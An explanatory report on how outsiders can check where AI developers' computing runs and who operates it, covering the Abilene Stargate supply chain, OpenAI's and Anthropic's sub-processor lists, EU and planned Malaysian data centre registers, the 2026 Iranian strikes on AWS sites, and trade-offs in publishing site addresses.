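# Checking where AI computing is done and by whom: disclosure lists, audits and inspections

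## What is being checked, and who stands between an AI developer and its computers?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need enormous amounts of computing power, first to train a model, which is the long computation that produces it, and then to run it for users. Both happen in data centres, which are large buildings that hold servers with specialised AI chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Some developers own their data centres. Many others rent computing from a cloud company. The cloud company may in turn rent the building from a second firm, which may have built it on land owned by a third.

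Outsiders therefore often find it hard to tell where a developer's models run, or whose staff have physical access to the machines. One remedy is a disclosure list, a published list of the sites or subcontractors that a company uses. A site is a data centre building or campus at one address. A subcontractor is any company that a supplier of computing engages to provide part of the service, however far down the chain. A disclosure list is worth little unless it is complete and up to date and somebody other than the company can check it.

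### The layers of supply

The chain starts with the landowner, who often also arranges the connection to the power grid. A builder designs and constructs the data centre, usually with money from investors and banks, and the building's legal owner may be a company that exists only to hold it. A colocation operator then rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. The tenant typically owns the chips. It may use them itself, or it may be a cloud provider that sells computing on them over the internet. Sometimes a reseller buys that capacity and sells it on. The AI developer is at the end of the chain, and its engineers decide what the chips compute.

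One company can fill several of these roles. Google fills nearly all of them when it runs its own models on chips it designed. A "compute provider" is the company that supplies computing power to the developer, whether or not it owns the building or the chips, so the term can span several layers.

### One chain, in Abilene, Texas

An eight-building campus in Abilene has nearly every layer. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centres for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles its page *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* from satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. The page lists Oracle as the owner of the AI chips there and OpenAI as their user. Epoch estimates that the site has about as much computing capacity as 1.02 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

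Other documents describe the lower layers. Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024), Lancium leases about 90 acres to Crusoe. Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre. A joint venture that Crusoe (2024) announced with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, funded the first two buildings. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, covers the expansion to eight buildings, for which JPMorgan Chase arranged construction loans.

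All three of those announcements describe the tenant only as a "Fortune 100" company. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics identified it early as Oracle, based on previous reports, in *Crusoe signs $3.4bn joint venture with Blue Owl*. In September 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud, and that Oracle had begun delivering the racks of Nvidia chips in June. That announcement mentions Stargate but not OpenAI. OpenAI is named in a fact sheet by Oracle (2025) from the week before, which is marked "Confidential – Oracle Internal" and is posted on a US congressman's website. According to Raffetto's *Crusoe begins second phase of Abilene data center adding six buildings*, the original plan had one more layer, with Oracle subleasing the site to Microsoft for OpenAI's use.

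Someone who started from the state's building records would have had trouble getting this far. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for Building 1 lists the project as "Project Ludicrous", the address as 351 Lancium Way and the owner as Abilene DC 1, LLC. The department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 3 lists the project as "Project Plaid", the address as 615 FM 2404, the owner as Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, and the tenant as "Not Assigned". Neither filing mentions Oracle or OpenAI. Epoch AI's documentation gives a third address, 5502 Spinks Rd. The campus therefore has at least three addresses and two owners on paper, which makes it harder to match one list against another.

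Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle could each be called a provider. Lancium provides the land, Crusoe provides a working building, and Oracle provides the computing. Because OpenAI receives computing, Oracle is the compute provider in the sense defined above, with Crusoe as its colocation operator and Lancium a step further down. A company's role can differ between customers. Crusoe also sells its own cloud computing and would be the compute provider to those customers.

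Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* covers two more buildings on the plot next door. Oracle and OpenAI had planned to take them, but Microsoft did instead. Crusoe (2026) announced this 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft in March. The landlord and builder are the same as on the first campus, but the chip owner is different, and the user probably is too.

### Why a site's country does not settle who controls it

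Every company in the Abilene chain is American. In other chains, the companies at each layer may come from different countries, and more than one government can then claim authority over the same machines. A state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and international law also lets it claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this matters. They looked for existing and planned data centre projects in 193 countries by putting one standard question to the AI search tool Perplexity, and searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. For each project they recorded up to 26 variables from public sources, including the year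 of announcement, the investment, the form of ownership, any setbacks, and the nationality of the companies and governments involved. They reviewed every entry manually. Because chip counts are public for only a few projects, they used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the figures were 27% and 56%. Chinese companies operated 8% of projects, with 5% of the value, and other domestic operators accounted for only 11% of the value. A government that pays for a data centre at home to depend less on foreigners may therefore end up with a foreign company running it. Richardson and colleagues add that a legal claim alone does not amount to control, which also depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

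The exact shares are less reliable than the general finding. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the value. They say foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, which seems to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares. But the Chinese share includes Chinese firms inside China, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. They also estimate that the United States could have legal authority over 76% of the world's computing capacity, by adding the 54% located in the United States to 48% of the rest. The 48% is a share of investment, some of it only planned, but the estimate applies it to capacity already in place.

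The researchers counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Both Crusoe and Oracle would qualify at Abilene. If two such companies come from different countries, one government would have leverage over the building and the other over the customer's account.

### Who wants such lists

A business that passes personal data to an AI service has duties under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, forbids a supplier that processes personal data for a customer from bringing in another processor (a sub-processor) without the customer's authorisation. Such a customer needs to know which companies can access the data and in which country, but not who owns the land under the data centre.

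Export control authorities want to know where chips are, who uses them, and whether any have been diverted, meaning that they have gone to a place or user that the rules forbid. This scope is broad for the United States. Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

Host communities have money and land at stake. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) reports an estimated $22.6 million a year in city property tax from the eight buildings for 20 years. Residents do not always learn from the announcement which company will use the site. When Crusoe (2026) and Lancium announced a one-gigawatt campus in Childress, Texas, in July, they identified the customer only as "a leading hyperscale technology company", meaning one of the giant cloud and internet firms. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites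 stand* mentions a ban on future data centres in Lordstown and local opposition to a site in Michigan.

States that signed an agreement to limit AI development would need the most thorough checks. Each would want to know that the others had no undeclared data centres, and a list could leave some out even if every entry on it were true.

Regulators of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems also want a source of information other than the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed case for this in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They argued that oversight of AI companies often relies on what the companies report about themselves, and that the incentives to obscure information are growing. Compute providers stand between developer and regulator, and there are far fewer of them than banks, which already have to identify their customers and keep records for the authorities.

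Of the four roles Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers, two bear directly on lists and audits. As record keepers, providers would keep information on who used how much computing, most of which they already collect for billing. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and some properties of their work. Basic technical data would probably let a provider distinguish training a large model from running one, and measure the computing used, without reading the customer's code. A provider cannot currently establish which data went into the training, or whether the developer carried out a particular safety test, without access to that code and data. Heim and colleagues presented their proposal as a conceptual model and left open how well the methods would withstand evasion. They also wrote with a 2023 US executive order in mind, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

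Two difficulties remain even if the technical side works. First, some compute providers are part of an AI company or closely tied to one. Heim and colleagues recognized this and wanted internal use covered too, but a company that keeps records on itself is self-reporting, so someone else would have to audit it. Second, they deliberately put legal entities ahead of physical locations. In Abilene, that approach leads to Oracle, which has the customer account. A regulator who wanted to enter the building would have to go to Crusoe, and would first need to know that Crusoe was there.

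### Four claims that a list can make

An entry on a list looks like a single fact. A list as a whole can make four kinds of claim, and the evidence for them differs a good deal:

- existence: there is a data centre at this address;
- operation: this company runs it;
- coverage: these are all the sites;
- use: this is what the site is for.

Whether a site exists is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can look at satellite images and a campus of this size has permit records. Who runs it is harder to check, because the answer depends on contracts and on what "runs" means. Epoch's documentation defines a site's "owner" as the owner of the chips, which at Abilene is not the owner of the building. Epoch lists an owner for 86 of its 96 sites, but users for only 71.

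Outside observation cannot reliably show how a data center is being used. On March 24, 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked finished from above, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two, and Epoch suspected that they were not yet fully running. In April, Oracle said that 200 megawatts were operational, about the power of two buildings, which was consistent with that suspicion. Epoch had no company statement for Buildings 7 and 8, which make up a quarter of the campus's capacity. It estimated that they were in operation by November 1 because Building 8 had looked in March roughly as Building 3 had looked seven months before it started up. These inferences are sensible, and Epoch labels them as estimates, but counting cars cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering users' questions.

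Claims of existence, operation and use concern a list's correctness, which means that every entry on it is true. Claims of coverage concern its completeness, which means that nothing that belongs on it is missing. If $T$ is the set of sites a company really uses and $L$ is the set on its list, then correctness requires $L \subseteq T$ and completeness requires $T \subseteq L$. An auditor can check correctness by visiting each listed site, or a random sample of them. To check completeness, the auditor needs some knowledge of $T$ that doesn't come from the list.

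Suppose a company uses 44 sites and lists 40. An inspector visits all 40 and finds each as described. Every entry is correct, but one site in eleven is missing from the list, and visiting the same 40 again would not reveal the other four. Confirming entries therefore cannot show that a list is complete, though finding one unlisted site would show that it isn't. Independent researchers have the same problem with their own lists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that Epoch finds sites through company announcements, news, other databases, social media and satellite images. A data centre that escaped all of these would be absent from its data, and nothing in the data would show that it was missing.

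Checking that a list is complete also requires a rule for what counts as one site. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, within roughly 10 kilometres, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The OpenAI and Microsoft campuses in Abilene are neighbours and both Crusoe projects, so they could arguably count as one site under that rule, though Epoch lists them as two. Crusoe could honestly list one site or two, and an auditor who had not settled the counting rule beforehand would have no grounds for calling the shorter list incomplete.

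## What do today's lists of compute providers and sites disclose?

AI developers and cloud companies publish lists of their sub-processors, the companies that handle personal data on their behalf. Some governments also collect information about data centres in their territory, or plan to. These records are made for other purposes, so anything they show about where a developer's models run is mostly a by-product.

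### Why developers publish lists of sub-processors

The developers' lists stem from Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a business puts personal data into an AI service, the business is normally the "controller", which decides how and why to use the data, and the AI developer is its "processor". Under Article 28(2), the processor needs the controller's written authorisation to use a sub-processor, which is another company it engages to process the data. The authorisation can be for a particular company or a general one given in advance. If it is general, the processor must tell the controller about any planned addition or replacement so that the controller can object. Article 28(4) requires the processor to impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor by contract (a "flow-down clause"), and the processor remains liable to the controller if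 the sub-processor fails to meet them.

Neither paragraph requires a public list. A developer could instead write to each of its business customers, but a web page is much easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on a general authorisation plus a web page.

Anthropic and OpenAI have different terms for notifying customers of new sub-processors and handling objections. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* promises "reasonable notice" before a new sub-processor gets access to customers' personal data. The customer then has 15 days to object on reasonable privacy or security grounds, or is treated as having consented. OpenAI (2025), in its data processing addendum, gives customers 30 days from the notice to object. It can give notice in a blog post or inside the product, and customers must subscribe to get it by email. If OpenAI and a customer cannot settle an objection, either may end the affected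 services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. Anthropic's addendum provides only for good-faith talks. OpenAI's main clause does not promise notice before the change, though a schedule for UK data treats that clause as setting a period of prior notice. Both contracts let customers carry out an audit about once a year at their own expense.

Both contracts also tie the list to personal data that customers submit, which leaves out much of the supply chain. A company that hosts a training run does not belong on the list if the run uses no customer's personal data, even if its cluster is the developer's largest. The list also leaves out companies that do not process the data, such as a landlord that supplies a building, power and cooling but has no access to the data, or an investor that owns chips and leases them to a cloud company. At Abilene, Oracle belongs on OpenAI's list if customers' data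 pass through the campus, but Crusoe and Lancium probably do not. If OpenAI used the campus only for training, that use would not require it to list any of the three.

Anthropic's spending indicates how much computing the rule can miss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at least 66% of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving customers. But Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool for all workloads, so the same data centre may train models and serve customers, in which case its provider would fall under the rule. The spending split therefore doesn't show what share of Anthropic's sites is missing from its list.

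### OpenAI's list: countries, but no sites

OpenAI (2026) last updated its main sub-processor list on July 9. It has 19 outside companies, and for each one OpenAI gives the products concerned, the place of processing and the purpose. Most of them are not compute providers. TaskUs, for example, moderates content and answers support requests from the Philippines, and Okta handles logins. Six companies are there for "cloud infrastructure":

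- Microsoft, in 23 countries;
- Oracle, in Brazil, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- Google Cloud, in Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- CoreWeave, in Norway, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- Cerebras, in Canada and the United States;
- Amazon Web Services, in the United States.

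Together these entries cover 25 countries. All six companies serve the API, which other businesses use to build on OpenAI's models, and the Enterprise, Edu and Business versions of ChatGPT. A customer can learn that its data might be in Malaysia, where Oracle would handle them, but not whether they have ever been there. OpenAI gives no cities or addresses for these companies. "United States" is listed for all six and could mean Abilene or any other campus in the country, so an inspector could not use this list to choose a building to visit.

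Some of the company names are also imprecise. "Google Cloud Platform" and "Oracle Cloud Infrastructure" are names of services, and "Cerebras" is listed without a legal form. Someone looking up the contracting company in a corporate register would have to guess which one it was.

The list covers almost nothing in the consumer versions of ChatGPT. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it mentions only web pages they create with a feature called ChatGPT Sites. This fits the legal duty, because OpenAI has no business customer whose authorisation it needs when it serves consumers. OpenAI (2026) has a separate list for its advertising tools, updated on June 12. Microsoft and Google Cloud appear on both lists. Anyone who wanted to identify all of OpenAI's sub-processors would have to find and merge every list.

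The main list has grown quickly. OpenAI (2025) listed 16 countries for Microsoft in the version that took effect on April 30, 2025, and has since added seven, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. Reuters covered the addition of Google Cloud in *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). OpenAI and Google had finalised their deal in May 2025, and Reuters had reported it in June from an unnamed source. Google Cloud was on the list by mid-July, which officially confirmed the deal some weeks after the leak. The delay did not necessarily breach the GDPR duty, because the duty applies when a supplier is about to handle customers' data, which can be long after the contract is signed.

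### Anthropic's list: "Worldwide"

Anthropic's list has become longer and less precise about the location of its main cloud supplier. An older version of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* had ten entries. It gave Google Cloud's location as "United States", and the only other company it listed for cloud infrastructure was Cloudflare, which delivers web content from servers near the user. By July 2026 the list had 20 entries, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that automatically captures companies' policy pages. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure were each listed as cloud infrastructure for all products, with the location "Worldwide". ConductAtlas's summary of an October 15 capture includes the same three clouds, but a language model wrote that summary and nobody checked it.

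An entry of "Worldwide" gives an auditor almost nothing to check, because it would be true of almost any set of sites. Even finding a data centre in a country that no customer expected would not prove it wrong. Anthropic is more specific about its smaller suppliers, listing South Africa for Nutun, which does user support, and the United Kingdom for Yoti, which verifies identities. But customers cannot find out from the list which countries house the machines that run the model.

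Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that customers in regulated industries often have to store data within a particular country or region, and that Anthropic expects a deal with Amazon to help by adding capacity in Europe and Asia. Those customers would have to ask Anthropic or the cloud company directly where their data is stored.

SpaceX itself was not on the July list. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic expected to have the capacity within the month and said the added capacity would directly benefit subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid consumer versions, according to the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*.

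The gap may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic limited the older list to cases where it acts as a processor, such as its work for business customers, which would not normally include consumer subscriptions. However, the newer list includes Persona and Yoti, which serve only the consumer products, so Anthropic does not seem to apply that limit strictly. SpaceX might also supply machines without processing data in the legal sense, or the list might have been out of date. An outsider cannot tell which of these explanations applies, either for SpaceX or for any other name missing from a list whose scope depends on contracts the reader cannot see.

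### What investors learn that customers do not

Anthropic's papers for its planned stock market listing cover more suppliers. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes a draft prospectus from September 2026 with commitments to six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, the chip companies Broadcom and AMD, and xAI, which SpaceX had acquired in January. Only the first three were on the sub-processor list in July. The list could still be complete by its own standard, because Broadcom's part, for instance, consists of equipment leases, and much of the capacity in these deals is for later years.

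Anthropic's prospectus also has gaps. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared an amended version from November 10 with the 2026 securities filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. The newsletter counted 18 relationships, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both sides named each other in four, only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the other party named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Akamai, a cloud company, disclosed a commitment from Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. CoreWeave mentioned its tie with Anthropic only in press releases and an investor presentation.

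Cape Fear Advisors found that the size of the contract relative to the supplier's revenue explained most of the difference in whether suppliers named Anthropic. The four companies whose yearly contract value was at least 39% of revenue all named Anthropic in a filing. Alphabet and Microsoft, at 4.1% and 2.1%, did not, and Alphabet described its counterparty only as "a private company". Amazon was the exception, naming Anthropic even though the contract was only 1.5% of its revenue. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because securities filings are meant to tell investors what matters to a company's finances. A customer could therefore fill several data centres and still be too small relative to Alphabet's revenue for Alphabet to name it.

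Investor documents sometimes cover parts of the supply chain that data protection law leaves out. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report by Fortune magazine, the prospectus describes the Nvidia chips behind the SpaceX deals as SpaceX's property. It also describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which other companies will provide the real estate, power and operation of data centres while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Those landlords and power suppliers would have no reason to appear on a sub-processor list, although the operators' staff would have physical access to the data centres.

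### One step further down the chain

OpenAI and Anthropic list only the companies they engage directly. To see which subcontractors a cloud company uses, a customer has to check the cloud company's own list.

Google Cloud publishes a detailed list. For each outside company, it gives the legal entity, registered address, country of registration, company or tax number, and any parent company. It also gives the company's services and activity and the countries where the processing takes place. For Accenture, which provides technical support, it adds ten local subsidiaries, one for each country. Readers can use these details to find the exact company in a public register, which is often impossible with the developers' lists.

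A registered address doesn't show where a company does its work, though. Google Cloud lists Innodata, which labels data, at the address of a corporate registration agent in Wilmington, Delaware, but Innodata does the labelling in India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Nearly all the companies in Google Cloud's main table provide technical support, label data or transcribe speech. Only one, Eviden USA, manages a hosting environment, for a service called Bare Metal Solution in ten countries. Google Cloud lists Eviden even though it notes that the staff who do this work need no access to customers' data. A cloud company could list the operators of its rented buildings on the same basis, but no company in the table is listed as a landlord, a colocation operator or an owner of chips. An OpenAI customer who goes from OpenAI's disclosures to Google Cloud's table therefore won't learn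 who owns the building.

Companies can also list each other. Cloudflare (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as sub-processors for its AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to AI models, while both developers list Cloudflare. Cloudflare refers readers to a description of OpenAI's cloud providers for OpenAI's location. It gives Anthropic's location as the United States, but nine months later Anthropic listed "Worldwide" for each of its three cloud providers. Cloudflare may have meant the country of the company it signed with, or the locations may have changed in between. For Workers AI, its own service for running models, Cloudflare lists CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in England, again without naming a site.

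### Lists for governments

Governments can collect information from data centre operators. In the European Union, the Energy Efficiency Directive and Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 require operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year to a European database. This threshold is low for AI, since one of the Abilene buildings uses about 200 times as much power. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

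The reports include each data centre's name, owner, operator and municipality, along with figures such as floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. The database therefore identifies the landlord and the building's operator, who are missing from the sub-processor lists. Because it is meant to measure energy efficiency, it does not cover who owns the chips or which AI developer uses them. The public version contains only totals for each member state and for the EU as a whole. Authorities can read the entries for individual sites, which are confidential. The directive also requires owners and operators to publish the information themselves, except where it is a trade secret or confidential.

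Malaysia is planning a register to keep track of chips that the United States does not want to reach China. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would require data centres to disclose how much electricity they use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they import. Companies that apply to build new data centres would also have to disclose the operator and the location.

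The plan was narrower than it first sounded. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reported later that month that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to Johari. A site that used only other chips would have nothing to declare. Undeclared chips also use power, which would make a site's declared chip count harder to compare with its electricity consumption.

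Malaysia's ministry also lacks information on who uses the chips. Johari said it was still gathering customer information and did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. The US rule depends on this information because it covers data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Since November 19, these data centres have had 90 days to obtain a US licence.

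Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia quoted by The Straits Times, called the gap understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He added that colocation operators in particular may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. This is a more serious problem than secrecy, because a law can override a confidentiality agreement but operators cannot report names they don't know. To learn who the users are, Malaysia would have to put the same disclosure duty on the tenants who own the servers and on anyone to whom they resell capacity.

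None of this is in force yet. Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to bring it to parliament in 2027, if the government approves. For now, the country has its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, plus requirements from July 2025 on the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of US origin.

OpenAI's entry for Oracle in Malaysia shows how hard it is to connect the two kinds of list. OpenAI's list gives the public the names of the developer, the cloud company and the country. The planned register might give the Malaysian government a building's location, its operator and the number of controlled chips in it. To connect them, someone would also need to know which Malaysian buildings Oracle uses, and so far neither list is set to include that.

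The table below compares the five lists. "Customer" means the AI developer or other company that uses the computing. The Malaysia column describes the plan as of November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, as captured by ConductAtlas | Google Cloud | EU database | Malaysia (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site address | No, countries only | No, "Worldwide" for the three clouds | No, countries of processing and companies' registered addresses | Municipality, not public for single sites | Location, for new projects |
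| Operator | Cloud company, not the building's operator | Cloud company, not the building's operator | One hosting manager, for one service | Yes, not public for single sites | Yes, for new projects |
| Chip owner | No | No | No | No | Not among the announced data |
| Subcontractors | Direct ones that handle customers' data | Direct ones that handle customers' data | Direct ones, plus some of their subsidiaries | No | Not among the announced data |
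| Customer | OpenAI itself | Anthropic itself | No | No | Ministry still gathering this |
| Last update | July 9, 2026 | Undated, captured July 21, 2026 | No date beside the entries | Yearly reports | Bill expected in 2027 |
| Outside check | Customers' audit rights under contract | Customers' audit rights under contract | None given in the list | Operators report on themselves | Not yet specified |

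## How much of a list can be made public?

None of these lists lets the public look up the address where a developer's models run. Companies give security and commercial reasons for withholding addresses. The security argument was tested in 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon had told the public only which regions they were in.

### What outsiders can correct

Publishing a site's address lets people nearby check the list against what they see. A neighbour can report that the building is empty, and an electrician who works there can report that a different company runs it. A journalist can also use the address to find the local office that holds the permits and contracts.

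Outsiders can find out quite a lot once they know where to ask. FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* describes how two students at the University of Mary Washington used Virginia's freedom of information law to obtain the confidentiality agreements that the city of Fredericksburg and five counties had signed with data centre developers. A sixth county was "largely unresponsive". The same kind of request could also be used to check an entry on a list of sites.

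People at a data centre don't always know whose servers are inside, though. In 2018 WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from 2015 with the addresses of more than 100 data centres. At one building in Manassas, Virginia, Amazon used the fictitious name "Vandalay Industries" on badges and in letters to the building manager, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld*. A guard there could have confirmed that the building was a data centre, but might not have known that it belonged on a list of Amazon's sites. Publishing a list therefore helps more with finding false addresses than missing ones.

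How much of a list of AI data centres can be made public is still mostly a matter of debate. The closest precedent is in the clothing industry, where some brands publish their factories' addresses.

### The attacks in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI, a British defence institute, considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Its *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes the attack as the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Chan's *Iran’s revenge* (Associated Press, 2026).

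Some of the damage was permanent. AWS divides each region into zones, separate clusters of one or more data centres. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region became unavailable. By mid-September AWS could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere in time, but Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain, UAE* that some lost data permanently.

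Keeping addresses secret did not prevent any of this. Amazon usually does not disclose how many data centres it has, only that they are in 39 regions, three of them in the Middle East. The leaked document from 2015 would not have helped Iran, because it covered nine countries, none of them in the Gulf. Mike Chapple, an IT professor whom Chan quotes, said such large buildings are hard to hide. After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published its own list of about 30 targets. According to Desmarais (2026), in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, the list included offices of Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir as well as data centres.

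In a video in April, an officer of Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens complete and utter annihilation of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* describes how the video zoomed in on apparently empty desert in Google Maps, then switched to a night view of the whole campus. According to the caption, nothing stayed hidden from Iran, even if Google hid it. The empty patch on the map, whatever the reason for it, had not kept the site secret.

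Iran seems to have known much less about what the buildings were for. The Revolutionary Guard told state media that it had attacked to identify the data centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel ran military work there, because large cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where they host them. A public list that included each site's use could therefore help an attacker more than one with only addresses.

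The same is true of a list that shows which buildings back each other up. AWS designs many of its services to survive the loss of a zone, but the damage in Bahrain was more than they could withstand. Someone who knew which building belonged to which zone could pick the two or three whose loss would do the most harm. An inspector may need that information, but a neighbour can check whether a data centre exists without it.

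One war is limited evidence, and Iran is an unusually capable attacker. A list would save more effort for a small group planning arson or sabotage, which has no drones or reconnaissance of its own. It would save the group very little effort in finding a campus like Abilene, because permits, satellite images and the companies' own announcements already reveal the location. It would help more in finding a few rooms in a shared building. iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked* reported that the WikiLeaks document listed eight Sydney sites, six of them colocation sites. Anyone could find the colocation buildings, but the leak revealed that Amazon was a tenant.

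Keeping addresses secret may also become more useful. The UAE is considering smaller, dispersed sites and underground construction for a major AI project, according to The Times of Israel. Satellite images would show less of such sites, so an accurate list of addresses would be more valuable to both inspectors and attackers.

### Commercial secrets and confidentiality agreements

Some commercial reasons for secrecy are temporary. Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026) explains that a developer negotiating under a confidentiality agreement, or through an anonymous shell company, can pay less for land and get larger subsidies, or make towns compete against each other. Once the developer has bought the land and agreed the subsidy, it loses little of that advantage if the address is published. A list could leave out sites under negotiation and add them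 when the developer signs the contract or starts construction.

Non-disclosure agreements are common. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague found them in at least 25 of 31 cases in Virginia. But the industry can evidently do without some of them, since Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments. Bisnow calls this a first among the major technology firms. In August, Pennsylvania's governor banned them for data centre projects at the agencies he oversees.

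Other details stay sensitive for as long as the site exists. WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026) reports that when a local news outlet asked for the water contracts for a site Google had bought in Botetourt County, Virginia, the water authority blacked out the amounts. The buyer, the price and the size of the plot were public. Water and power use can help competitors estimate a site's capacity, so a company has a better case for hiding those figures than for hiding the address.

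The confidentiality clause for the European Union's data centre database does not draw this distinction. The European Commission copied it nearly word for word from Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) uncovered the lobbying, and legal experts warned that the clause might violate EU transparency rules. In May, members of the European Parliament demanded that the clause be removed (Pollet, 2026, *EU lawmakers push to scrap Microsoft-backed energy secrecy rule for data centers*). According to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, Microsoft had warned the Commission that without such a clause, campaign groups could obtain raw data on single sites through access-to-information requests. That concern is realistic, but it supports protecting particular figures, not the whole database.

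Secrecy agreements with tenants are a more serious obstacle to a voluntary list. A colocation operator that has promised a tenant secrecy can't publish the tenant's name without the tenant's consent. Royce Tan, the Malaysian analyst who pointed out these agreements, wants a secure and confidential way of reporting to the authorities, according to The Straits Times. This would keep the information from competitors, but it would also leave neighbours and journalists with nothing to check.

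### Three designs

A company could publish the exact addresses of its sites. It could publish only the regions and put the addresses in a confidential register that only a regulator or auditor can read. Or it could publish nothing and rely on the register alone. The table shows who could catch each kind of error.

| Error | Public addresses | Public regions, confidential addresses | Confidential register alone |
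|---|---|---|---|
| A listed site does not exist | Anyone who visits or finds an image | Inspector; outsiders only if the region has no such site at all | Inspector |
| The list names the wrong operator | Staff, landlords, competitors, inspector | Inspector | Inspector |
| A site is missing | Anyone who can connect an unlisted site to the company | Regulator; outsiders who can document more sites than the published number | Regulator, from tips and other records |
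| A site has closed or changed hands | Neighbours, staff, inspector | Inspector; outsiders if the regional number is now wrong | Inspector |
| The company has quietly changed an old list | Anyone who kept a copy | Anyone for the regions, regulator for the addresses | Regulator, if it keeps dated copies |

How well outsiders can check the second design depends heavily on how much it reveals about each region. If a company names only countries, as OpenAI does, finding an extra site in one of them would not show that the list is wrong. If OpenAI said it used four sites in a region and a journalist documented five, the entry would be false or out of date. The journalist would not need the four addresses, though connecting all five buildings to OpenAI could be difficult.

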